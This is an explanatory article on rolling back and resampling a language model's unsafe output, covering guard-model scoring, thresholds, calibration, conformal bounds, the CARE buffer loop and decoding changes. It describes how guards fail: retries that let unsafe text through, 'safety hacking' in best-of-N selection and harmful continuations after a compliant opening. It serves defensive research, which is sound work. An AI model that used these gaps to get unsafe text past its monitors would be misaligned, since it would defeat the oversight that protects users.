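# Rolling back and resampling unsafe language model output: retry limits, selection by safety score, and how the method fails

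## How generated text can be checked, discarded and written again

Rollback and resampling is a way of controlling a language model's text while the model is still writing it. A second program scores the text as it appears, and the system uses only this score to decide what to keep. When the score for the latest part is too low, the system discards that part, returns to an earlier point in the answer and generates again from there. It may retry several times, and may also produce several versions at once and keep the one with the best score. Researchers developed these methods to supplement ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but does not always work.

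### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the model as taking in a prefix, meaning all the text so far, and giving a probability for every possible next token. In its example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token, say "all", adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

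Write x for the user's prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, give the probability of the whole answer as a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first is conditioned on the earlier tokens. A single bad phrase therefore matters more than its length suggests, because it becomes part of the input to every later round. Ordinary generation has no step that removes a token, so errors tend to carry over from an inappropriate token into the text after it, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAIN*.

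Whether a second attempt is useful depends on how the program picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, the same prefix gives the same probabilities and therefore the same token, so a system that rolls back and decodes greedily will reproduce the passage it just discarded. Something has to change between attempts, and sampling provides that change by picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred and "that" eight times.

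Temperature controls how far the draws spread. It is a number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature piles probability onto the favourite, and a high one shares it out. If one treats the four words from the textbook as the entire vocabulary, the effect is easy to work out, along with the chance that two independent draws produce different words:

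| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Over a passage of forty tokens these small differences add up, so two samples will seldom match word for word, but they may still mean the same thing. If most of the probability after a prefix lies on harmful continuations, a new sample will most likely be harmful too. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, but some of them will be nonsense.

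Chat services commonly show each token as the model produces it, but discarding a sentence is of little use once the user has read it. A streaming system that uses rollback therefore needs a buffer that hides the most recent tokens until they have passed a check, as in *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The buffer adds a short wait for the user.

The other is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results called keys and values. The model needs these results for every token in the prefix to compute the next token, and storing them avoids recomputing them at each round. Suppose an answer has reached 200 tokens and the last 40 turn out to be unsafe. The program deletes the stored results for those 40, keeps those for the first 160 and continues from there. The model's input then contains nothing from the failed attempt, so the next draw comes from the same probabilities unless the designer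 changes the settings or adds a note about the failure.

### The loop

The remaining component is the guard model, a classifier that judges whether a text is safe. It is usually a language model, separate from the one writing the answer. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), the guard reads the prompt and answer together and estimates the probability that the pair is safe. This kind of number is called a safety score, and the system accepts a text if its score reaches a set threshold. Guard models pass some unsafe text and reject some safe text.

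Most systems in this field are variations on one procedure. It tracks the accepted text, which starts empty, and the number of failures, which starts at zero.

1. Generate the next segment, perhaps a sentence or forty tokens, from the prompt and the accepted text, and hold it in the buffer.
2. Score the prompt, the accepted text and the new segment together with the guard model.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, add the segment to the accepted text, show it to the user and set the count back to zero. Stop if the answer is complete; otherwise return to step 1.
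4. If the score falls short, roll back: delete the segment and its cache entries, and add one to the count.
5. If the count is still within the retry limit, return to step 1 for a new draw. A version that searches will draw several segments at this point, score them all and put forward the best.
6. If the count has passed the retry limit, give up and fall back. The system either lets a rejected segment through after all (it fails open) or ends with a refusal or a prepared safe reply (it fails closed).

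In an invented example, the threshold is 0.80 and the retry limit is three. A user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. The first segment advises writing down when the barking starts and ends for a week. It scores 0.98 and appears on the screen. The second segment suggests leaving something in the garden that would make the dog too drowsy to bark. It scores 0.12, so the system deletes it and begins its first retry. The next draw proposes frightening the dog with a loud device at the fence. It scores 0.55 and is also deleted. The third draw suggests taking the notes to the neighbour, who may not know that the dog barks when it is alone. It scores 0.96 and appears after the first segment, following a brief pause. If the third and fourth draws had also failed, the system would have used up its three retries. A system that fails closed might then have ended with a line about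 the local council's noise service.

Published systems fill in the details of these steps differently. Kang and colleagues check the text at the end of each claim. They find these points by looking for where a full stop or line break becomes likely, and they set a minimum segment length. After a failure, their program returns to the end of the previous claim. It compares the number of steps taken with the current length of the text instead of counting individual failures. When the gap grows too large, it switches from ordinary sampling to a version that deliberately disturbs the cache, with masking or random noise, to steer the text in a different direction. Their published pseudocode has no counterpart to step 6, so the loop continues if every claim fails.

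### Why go back instead of blocking or refusing

The simplest alternative is to let the model finish and then check the whole answer. Most open guard models work this way, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a version that judges each token as it arrives. Checking at the end gives the guard the full context, but if the answer is streamed, the user may read it before the guard has judged it. Checking at the end also treats the answer as a single block. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pages of correct code with one offensive comment, where discarding everything would be wasteful.

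Streaming guards reduce the delay by checking an answer as it is generated, but they still respond to unsafe text by blocking it. The guard in *FreoStream* (2026) either continues or blocks at each token, and *SentGuard* (2026) stops the answer when a sentence looks unsafe. In *SentGuard*'s tests, stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark, compared with checking complete responses. But a guard in the middle of an answer has not seen the rest of it, and *FreoStream* attributes two kinds of error to this missing context: blocking sensitive but benign text, and missing attacks. If the guard can only block, a false alarm ends a good answer. Rollback lets the model rewrite the answer instead, but it also gives unsafe text several chances to get past the guard.

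Going back part of the way also produces a different mix of answers from starting over. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that their claim-by-claim loop, without the disturbed sampling, yields the same distribution as generating whole answers and keeping only those that pass. Their main condition, that an unsafe claim makes every text beginning with it unsafe, does not look sufficient. Suppose that a model opens an answer with A or B with equal probability, and that both openings pass. Every continuation of A passes, but only one in ten continuations of B does. A system that starts over after each failure will end up with B in one accepted answer out of eleven, because it discards most answers that open with B. A system that redraws only the continuation keeps B half of the time, and then needs ten draws on average to find a continuation that passes. With a perfect guard, the choice would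 affect only the mix of safe answers and the amount of computation. An imperfect guard has more chances to make a mistake after openings like B, because it has to check more continuations.

Openings of type B are common enough to be the main reason for the approach. Safety training makes a refusal likely at the start of an answer but has much less effect later on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety-trained models differ most from their counterparts without safety training over the first few tokens of harmful answers. They plausibly attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. And when training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful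 beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. If an answer starts by complying, whether by chance or because an attacker arranged it, the model is likely to continue. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, saw the same tendency in newer models, and found that training a model to refuse mid-answer mostly moves the weak point further into the text.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) describe refusal training as prevention, since it lowers the probability that unsafe text appears at all. They argue for adding recovery because the range of possible prompts is practically endless and some unsafe beginnings will always get through. They hypothesise that a model can recognise unsafe text more easily once some of it exists than it can rule out every such text in advance. This seems reasonable, since a few sentences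 of an answer often show what an ambiguous request left unclear. But it supports checking during generation more firmly than it supports resampling from the same point. If a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, then a rollback that keeps the compliant beginning in the prefix also keeps most of what caused the unsafe continuation.

### How the methods developed

The first systems retried whole answers. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used rejection sampling with a limit of four samples, stopping at the first one whose toxicity score was low enough. The method fails open, because it returns the least toxic sample if none qualifies. Best-of-N is similar but always generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. RAIN (Li and colleagues, 2023) checks the answer while it is being written. The model evaluates its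 own partial text, and the program rewinds and searches among short continuations. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to emit a special reset token, at which the program discards everything before that token. CARE (Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a separate guard model, a hidden buffer and a maximum number of attempts. Sel and colleagues (2026) train models to signal how many of their latest tokens to withdraw, while *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover when their step-by-step reasoning has turned unsafe. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what goes wrong when a system samples many answers, removes those that a safety model rejects and returns the one that a second model, trained to score quality, rates highest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer has passed the safety model but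 is unsafe.

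## How partial text is scored for safety, and how far the score can be trusted

A guard model that judges an unfinished answer also needs the user's query, because whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on the question it answers. Hu and colleagues give their guard the query and everything generated so far, including the tokens still hidden in the buffer. They run it each time half a buffer of new tokens has accumulated, which is every 20 tokens with the 40-token buffer of their main experiments. Each token therefore goes through two checks before the user sees it, and the second check has 20 more tokens of context.

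Guards also receive instructions that define what counts as unsafe. The instructions for the generative version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, contain a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the required output format. The guard returns a label, a category and a line indicating whether the answer is a refusal. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the label can be "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", where "controversial" means that whether the text is harmful depends on the context or the application's policy.

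### From a word to a number

A bare verdict does not show how close the decision was. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get a score from a guard that answers in words. Just before it produces its verdict, the guard has a raw score z for every word it could produce. The calculation keeps the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", ignores the rest and turns the pair into a probability:

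P(safe) = e^z(safe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If the guard's raw scores are 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe", P(safe) is 0.82. This number measures how strongly the guard favours the word "safe" over "unsafe". Only a test on labelled texts can show whether 82% of texts with this score are safe.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, obtain the score in a different way. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in the response and estimates how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference:

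s = log P(response | prompt, unsafe) − log P(response | prompt, safe)

A positive s means that the response is more probable given the label "unsafe" than given the label "safe". If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the estimated probability that the response is unsafe is 1/(1 + e^−s), so s = 2 corresponds to 0.88. This design makes words throughout the response count toward the score, whereas a guard trained only to produce a verdict can learn to rely on a few telling phrases. A generator can also judge its own text, as in RAIN, but the method is then limited by how accurately the generator judges.

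### What a threshold trades away

Suppose a guard scores 1,000 segments, 900 of them safe and 100 unsafe. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold for accepting | Unsafe segments accepted | Safe segments rejected | Unsafe share of accepted text | Safe share of rejected text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 18 | 3.3% | 20% | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 63 | 1.8% | 43% | 0.69 |
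| 0.95 | 5 | 225 | 0.7% | 70% | 0.45 |

Most papers on guards report accuracy as F1, usually multiplied by 100. If C is the number of unsafe texts caught, M the number missed (false acceptances) and A the number of false alarms, F1 is 2C/(2C + M + A). In the table, F1 is highest at the threshold that lets 30 unsafe segments through, because the formula gives false alarms and false acceptances the same weight. In a rollback system, however, a false alarm uses up a retry, while a false acceptance puts unsafe text in front of the user. This is a reason to set the threshold above the value that maximises F1, but not so high that harmless answers start to exhaust the retry limit.

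The share of rollbacks that are mistakes also depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 segments were unsafe, the same guard at 0.80 would reject about 69 safe segments and catch eight or nine unsafe ones, so roughly nine out of ten rollbacks would be mistakes.

Published results for Qwen3Guard show how hard it is to choose one threshold for every use. The model has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On the user prompts of the Aegis benchmark, the largest generative version reached an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3 against 68.8. The Qwen team attribute this reversal to differences in the safety policies used to label the two sets. The two modes scored much closer together on most benchmarks of model responses,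 which are the text that rollback has to judge.

A guard can also rank texts roughly correctly but have a badly placed threshold. Lek and colleagues tested the smallest version of ShieldGemma, a family of guards from Google, on responses from a dataset called SafeRLHF. It scored 90.9 out of 100 on a measure of ranking that averages over all thresholds, but its F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 was 26.2. A different threshold would have fixed most of the problem. WildGuard, by contrast, was among the best guards at the fixed threshold, but it correctly classified only 77% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

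### Why unfinished text is harder to judge

Refusals often restate the request, so an opening that restates it does not show whether a refusal or instructions will follow. For example, if a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, the answer might begin "To read someone's messages without their knowledge". It might then continue "you would have to break the law, and I can't help with that", or it might give instructions.

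A guard can judge such a prefix as it stands, as Hu and colleagues' guard does, or it can estimate how the answer is likely to end. *Self-ReSET* counts a reasoning state as unsafe when an unsafe completion has become highly likely, even if no harm has appeared yet. If a guard looks only for harm that is already present, it will pass an opening such as "Sure, here is what you need", and every retry will start from it. A guard that forecasts can catch the opening itself. But a forecast depends on the generator, because models may differ widely in how often they refuse after the same prefix. The forecast may also become inaccurate after a rollback if the system changes the settings for the next attempt.

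The Qwen team combine the two standards when they label training data for their streaming guard. They cut an unsafe response off at each token and have several language models write continuations. A token becomes a candidate for the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. This forecast alone overestimates the danger, since some models write harmful text even after a harmless prefix. So a second model, instructed not to guess what follows, reads only the prefix and must also classify it as unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions and every token after it are labelled unsafe, so a guard trained on these labels learns to flag a response only once some harm is visible.

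When a guard scores the start of an answer, it has little text to use besides the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, on responses they had replaced with a single space, which is harmless. The guards gave these blank responses an average probability of 62% to 63% of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% to 29% after unsafe prompts, with Llama Guard 3 the lowest. Their scores therefore depended partly on the prompt, even though the task was to judge the response. In a rollback system with a threshold of 0.80, a bias of this size could lead the guard to reject the first few words of a good refusal. Resampling would not remove the bias, because the prompt would be the same.

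A guard can also give too much weight to a short fragment. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the scores. Several guards jumped from low confidence to near certainty that the prompt was unsafe as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, even when the rest of the sentence made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. The test used prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about partial responses, but guards that react this way to prompts will probably do the same with responses. In another test, several guards became much less accurate when the decisive phrase came early in a long prompt. If this holds for responses too, a guard that misses an unsafe passage on the first check is less likely to catch it later, when more harmless text has followed.

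### Guards built for streaming

An ordinary guard can check a prefix submitted as a finished response, but it must reprocess all the text so far at every check. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has already processed the earlier tokens, so it only needs to process the new one. It is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's prompt and one that labels each response token as it arrives.

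A guard that judges every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one safe token in a thousand, independently each time, it would interrupt 26% of safe 300-token answers. The Qwen team therefore require two unsafe or controversial labels in a row before the guard acts, and *Self-ReSET* requires two unsafe labels in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the figure to about 0.03%. But neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, so real errors cluster and the actual benefit must be smaller.

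The three sizes of the whole-response version had average F1 scores of 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9 on seven English benchmarks of model responses. The streaming versions scored 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1. A loss of two or three points seems modest for a guard that judges a response before it is complete. Both sets of averages somewhat overstate how well the guard would perform in deployment, because they use the better of the strict and loose modes on each benchmark, while an operator has to choose one mode in advance.

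F1 gives little information about timing, however, because tests of streaming guards usually count a response as flagged if the guard fires at any point. If the response is unsafe, a guard that fires on the third word for no good reason gets the same credit as one that fires when the harm begins. The Qwen team measured timing separately, on 813 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In about 86% of cases, the guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence. On 569 samples that also contained a model's step-by-step reasoning, detection was slower and came within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Delay matters for rollback because the buffer is short. If a guard fires 100 tokens after the harm begins and the buffer holds 40, the user has already seen 60 tokens of harmful text.

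Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite fault in Qwen's guard in *NExT-Guard*. They took 300 responses with an easily located unsafe part, had people mark the first unsafe token, and compared its position with where each guard fired. The 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard fired systematically too early, as did another guard trained on token-level labels. Their own guard fired close to the human-marked position. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Qwen team's test required only that the guard identify the right sentence, and it used different responses. The human labels also mark where explicit harm begins, so a guard that correctly predicts the harm a few words ahead is counted as too early. In a rollback system, firing early may even help if it removes the words that were leading to the harm.

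NExT-Guard needs no token-level labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Fang and colleagues compared the features' activity on texts labelled safe or unsafe as a whole and kept the features, typically 32, whose activity differed most between the two groups relative to its spread. At each token, the guard adds up the activity of these features, weighted by how well each one separates safe from unsafe texts, and interrupts the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold.

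They report an average F1 of 84.3 on responses, against 77.0 for the best earlier streaming guard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The individual results are less impressive:

| Response benchmark | NExT-Guard | Streaming Qwen3Guard, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Without SafeRLHF, the averages would be 82.1 for NExT-Guard and 83.7 for Qwen3Guard. SafeRLHF results are also inconsistent across studies. Llama Guard 3 scored 44.1 on it in Fang and colleagues' tests but 88.6 in Lek and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the two teams used different samples or labels under the same name. NExT-Guard's timing and its ability to work without token labels are stronger reasons to use it than its average accuracy.

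Two other guards act after reading very little of a response. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained on about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token labels assigned by a simple heuristic. After reading an average of the first 18% of a response, it reached over 95% of the performance of guards that read the whole response. This monitor is the other guard that fired too early in Fang and colleagues' test. *SentGuard* stopped unsafe responses after 4.7% to 26.7% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark. A low percentage means that the user sees less harmful text, but it may also mean that the guard is reacting largely to the query, as Llama Guard did with blank responses. The percentage alone does not show whether it is.

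### Calibration

A threshold of 0.80 invites the reading that accepted text is at least 80% likely to be safe. This holds only if the guard is calibrated, which means that of all texts it rates 80% safe, 80% really are. The standard measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers take each verdict with its confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to the label it chose. They sort the verdicts into M bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

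ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m, and n is the total. In an invented test of 100 verdicts, three bins contain entries:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 70 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.112 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

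The ECE is 0.132, or 13.2%. Every gap in this example comes from overconfidence, but the formula ignores the direction of the error, so an equally underconfident guard would have the same ECE. A guard can also have a low ECE without being useful. If 90% of texts are safe, a guard that labels every text safe with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but detects no unsafe text.

Liu and colleagues measured nine guards on public benchmarks of prompts and responses. For judging responses, the best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.4%, from a guard called MD-Judge, and the worst was 28.0%. For prompts, WildGuard did best with 14.4%. They note that values above 10% usually count as poor. On one set of prompts whose scores they plotted, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Such overconfidence makes adjusting the threshold less effective.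 If the unsafe texts that slip through mostly score 0.98, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 will stop few of them and produce more false alarms.

These guards date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking texts, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.8%, against 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. It also made substantially more errors with a confidence above 90%. Lek and colleagues were testing their own guard, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

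Calibration also varies with the text being scored. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8, but its ECE was 34.9%. Guards were generally better calibrated on the responses to those prompts, though the result depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% over ten generators. Some of this spread may be noise, because each generator accounts for only part of the test set. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on the output of a single model, as Llama Guard was, generalise less well. A rollback threshold chosen for one generator therefore needs a new test when the operator replaces the generator, even if the guard stays the same.

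### What corrections achieve

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's two raw scores by a temperature T, just as sampling does with a generator's raw scores. A T above 1 moves every final score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a text that scored 0.99 scores 0.91. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank input, records which way the guard leans when there is nothing to judge, and corrects later scores for that leaning. The average ECE on responses, in per cent, changed as follows for five of the nine guards:

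| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |

Temperature scaling gave small improvements for eight of the nine guards and made the best one worse. Contextual calibration worked better on prompts, where it lowered the average error for most guards, but on responses it often made calibration much worse.

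A more basic limitation for rollback is that temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so a system that picks the candidate with the best safety score will still pick the same one. With a single fixed threshold, scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. With T = 2, for example, a cut-off of 0.95 accepts exactly the texts that scored at least 0.997 before scaling. Scaling makes the threshold easier to interpret, but it cannot correct cases where the guard scores an unsafe text as safer than a safe one.

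Other researchers address confidence with extra training. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a penalty for badly calibrated confidence during training and lets the guard decide only when its confidence is high enough, passing other cases to a person or a stronger model. Without part of this penalty, the guard was accurate on the cases it decided but left most cases undecided on unfamiliar types of input. A live rollback loop seldom has time to wait for a person, so undecided cases would have to go to a larger guard or count as rejections. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, their lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%, though they still ranked verdicts well by reliability.

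### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Conformal inference, a family of statistical methods, can set a threshold without assuming the guard's probabilities are accurate. To limit false acceptances, an engineer collects n texts that people have labelled unsafe and scores them with the guard. For a target false acceptance rate α, let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. The system then accepts a new text only if it scores above the k-th highest of these scores.

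With 199 unsafe texts and a target of 5%, k is 10. If the next unsafe text comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It passes only if it ranks in the top ten, so its probability of passing is 10/200, or 5%. This holds even if the guard is badly overconfident, but a poor guard produces a threshold so high that most safe text fails too. Strict targets also need a lot of data. A target of 0.1%, for example, requires at least 999 unsafe texts.

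The method assumes that the new text and the collected texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This holds, for example, when all the texts are drawn independently from the same source. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. The 5% is an average over all kinds of unsafe text and over possible collections of examples, so the rate could be 1% for insults and 30% for dangerous medical advice.

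Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a chat service, because what real users write can differ substantially from curated test prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) discusses this weakness in thresholds that engineers set on harmless prompts to limit false alarms. A threshold that stays within the limit on the curated prompts may produce too many false alarms in use. A sample of ordinary unsafe text also does not represent adversarial text, which can cause guards to misclassify it.

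Rollback makes the assumption even harder to meet. The collected examples would have to be prefixes written by the same generator and cut where the system makes its checks, because a threshold set on finished responses carries no guarantee for unfinished ones. Retries add to the problem because they continue from prefixes at which the guard has just rejected something, and those prefixes are unlikely to be typical. A 5% limit applies to each unsafe text the guard checks, so the chance that at least one gets through grows with the number of attempts. If the system also searches among the texts that pass, the average error rate is an even less reliable guide to the text it delivers, because of the safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues describe.

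## Rolling back to an earlier point and changing the next attempt

When the guard rejects a passage, the system needs rules for how much text to delete and what to change on the next attempt. Hu and colleagues built CARE, which always deletes the same number of tokens. They compared several options for the next attempt, from changing nothing to having the model criticise its own rejected text.

### The rollback loop in CARE

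The user sees everything except the newest b tokens, which stay in the buffer. Each time the model adds a token, the oldest one in the buffer moves onto the screen. In the main experiments, b is 40 and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens (b/2).

Suppose that the model has written 100 tokens. The user can see tokens 1 to 60, and the buffer holds tokens 61 to 100.

1. The guard reads the user's query and all 100 tokens, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.
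2. If the verdict is safe, the model writes another 20 tokens, and tokens 61 to 80 move onto the screen in the meantime.
3. If the verdict is unsafe, the program deletes tokens 61 to 100 and takes the KV cache back 40 steps, so that it covers only the query and the first 60 tokens.
4. The model writes 40 new tokens in their place, with whatever change the designer has chosen for retries.
5. The guard checks the whole text again. If the new tokens fail too, the program deletes them and goes back to step 4, until it reaches the maximum number of attempts and lets generation continue anyway.

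The change in step 4 affects only the replacement tokens. Once they pass, the model goes back to writing normally. Earlier methods of this kind altered every token of every answer, including answers that were already harmless.

### What the return point costs

CARE goes back 40 tokens regardless of where the harm began. Suppose it began at token 70. If the guard detects it at token 80, the buffer holds tokens 41 to 80, and the program discards 29 harmless tokens along with the harmful ones. If the guard detects it at token 100, only nine harmless tokens are lost. If the guard detects it at token 120, tokens 70 to 80 are already on the screen. The program cannot go back past token 80, so the next attempt starts from a prefix that ends in eleven tokens of harmful text.

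The guard in these experiments, a classifier called HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, may flag harmful text late. Its instructions exclude vague or very short instances of harm. This makes sense for finished answers, but it could lead the classifier to let the first words of a harmful passage through.

Even when the guard reacts in time, a rollback can be too short, because the opening that agrees to the request may lie far outside the buffer. Returning to the start would remove the agreement, but it would also discard any good text written since then, and the system would have to hide the whole answer until it was finished. A chat program could instead erase text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

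A test by Hu and colleagues suggests that going further back helps. They allowed a single retry and varied the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens. As the buffer grew, the share of harmful responses fell to about 1%, with some loss of quality. With a 20-token buffer, extra retries stopped lowering the share at about 4.5%. The test does not isolate the effect of the return point, because a larger buffer also gives the guard more text to judge before the user sees any of it and lengthens the passage that the model writes under the changed conditions.

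Rolling back a fixed distance can also force the new attempt to start in the middle of a sentence. Kang and colleagues' claim-by-claim rollback avoids this, but it returns to the same point after every failure, so it cannot undo a mistake made before that point.

### Changing the token probabilities

Plain resampling relies on chance alone. The other options in CARE change either the next-token probabilities or the text the model continues from.

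Contrastive decoding uses a second model as an example of what to avoid. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The second model was an uncensored version of it, with added instructions to obey every command and to ignore moral and legal constraints. At each step both models give every possible next token a raw score l, and the program subtracts one from the other:

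l′(token) = l_generator(token) − α × l_uncensored(token)

The number α sets the strength. In an invented example, the model is about to start a sentence and has three candidates. "First" would begin a list of instructions and scores 5 with the generator and 7 with the uncensored model. "However" would begin a warning and scores 4 and 1. A word that makes no sense here scores −3 and −6. The probabilities come out as follows:

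| α | "First" | "However" | Nonsensical word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 86% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% |

At moderate strength the subtraction works as intended. At full strength the nonsensical word is as likely as the warning, because the formula favours any word the uncensored model scores low, including words that do not fit. This may explain a result from Hu and colleagues' pilot study, which applied contrastive decoding to every token. At α = 1, the quality score of answers that were already safe without it fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

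Reward-guided decoding adds a bonus for safety instead:

l′(token) = l_generator(token) + β × r(token)

To find r, the program appends the candidate token to the text and takes the guard's raw score for a "safe" verdict. It does this only for the generator's ten highest-scoring tokens and rules out the rest, so a safe token in eleventh place cannot appear. β has to be large because one token seldom changes the guard's score much. Suppose the only two candidates are "First", with r = 1.0, and "However", with r = 1.3, and the generator scores are the same as before. Then β = 1 raises the probability of "However" from 27% to 33%, and β = 10 raises it to 88%.

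### Changing the context

The third option, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, adds text to the prefix instead of changing the scores. After a rollback, the program sends the model a separate prompt containing the query, the rejected answer, and an instruction to write a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts this criticism at the start of the empty buffer, and the model continues until the buffer is full. If the criticism is longer than the buffer, the program keeps only the first 40 tokens.

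The model writes the criticism with the rejected passage in its input. It then continues the answer from the query, the text already displayed and the criticism, so the new attempt can draw on the earlier failure without the harmful wording in the input.

The criticism also becomes part of the answer. In one published example, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives, and the final text contains three apologies, two of them followed by suggestions that the guard also rejected. A user would surely notice these apologies and might wonder what they were for, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user. The apologies can also weaken the check, because an apology is harmless in itself and can take up much of a 40-token buffer, so the buffer may pass before the model has returned to the subject.

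### Results on BeaverTails

Hu and colleagues tested the options on BeaverTails, a benchmark for the safety and quality of answers, with a 40-token buffer and at most five interventions. The table shows results for contrastive and reward-guided decoding at their strongest settings, α = 1 and β = 10.

| Change on the next attempt | Harmful response rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 10.06% | 58.34 |
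| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The quality score comes from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with one it had written itself. A score of 50 means the two were equally good on average. GPT-4o's instructions cover helpfulness, relevance and concision but not safety, so a harmful answer could score well. Plain resampling's lead in quality may come partly from harmful answers that it let through.

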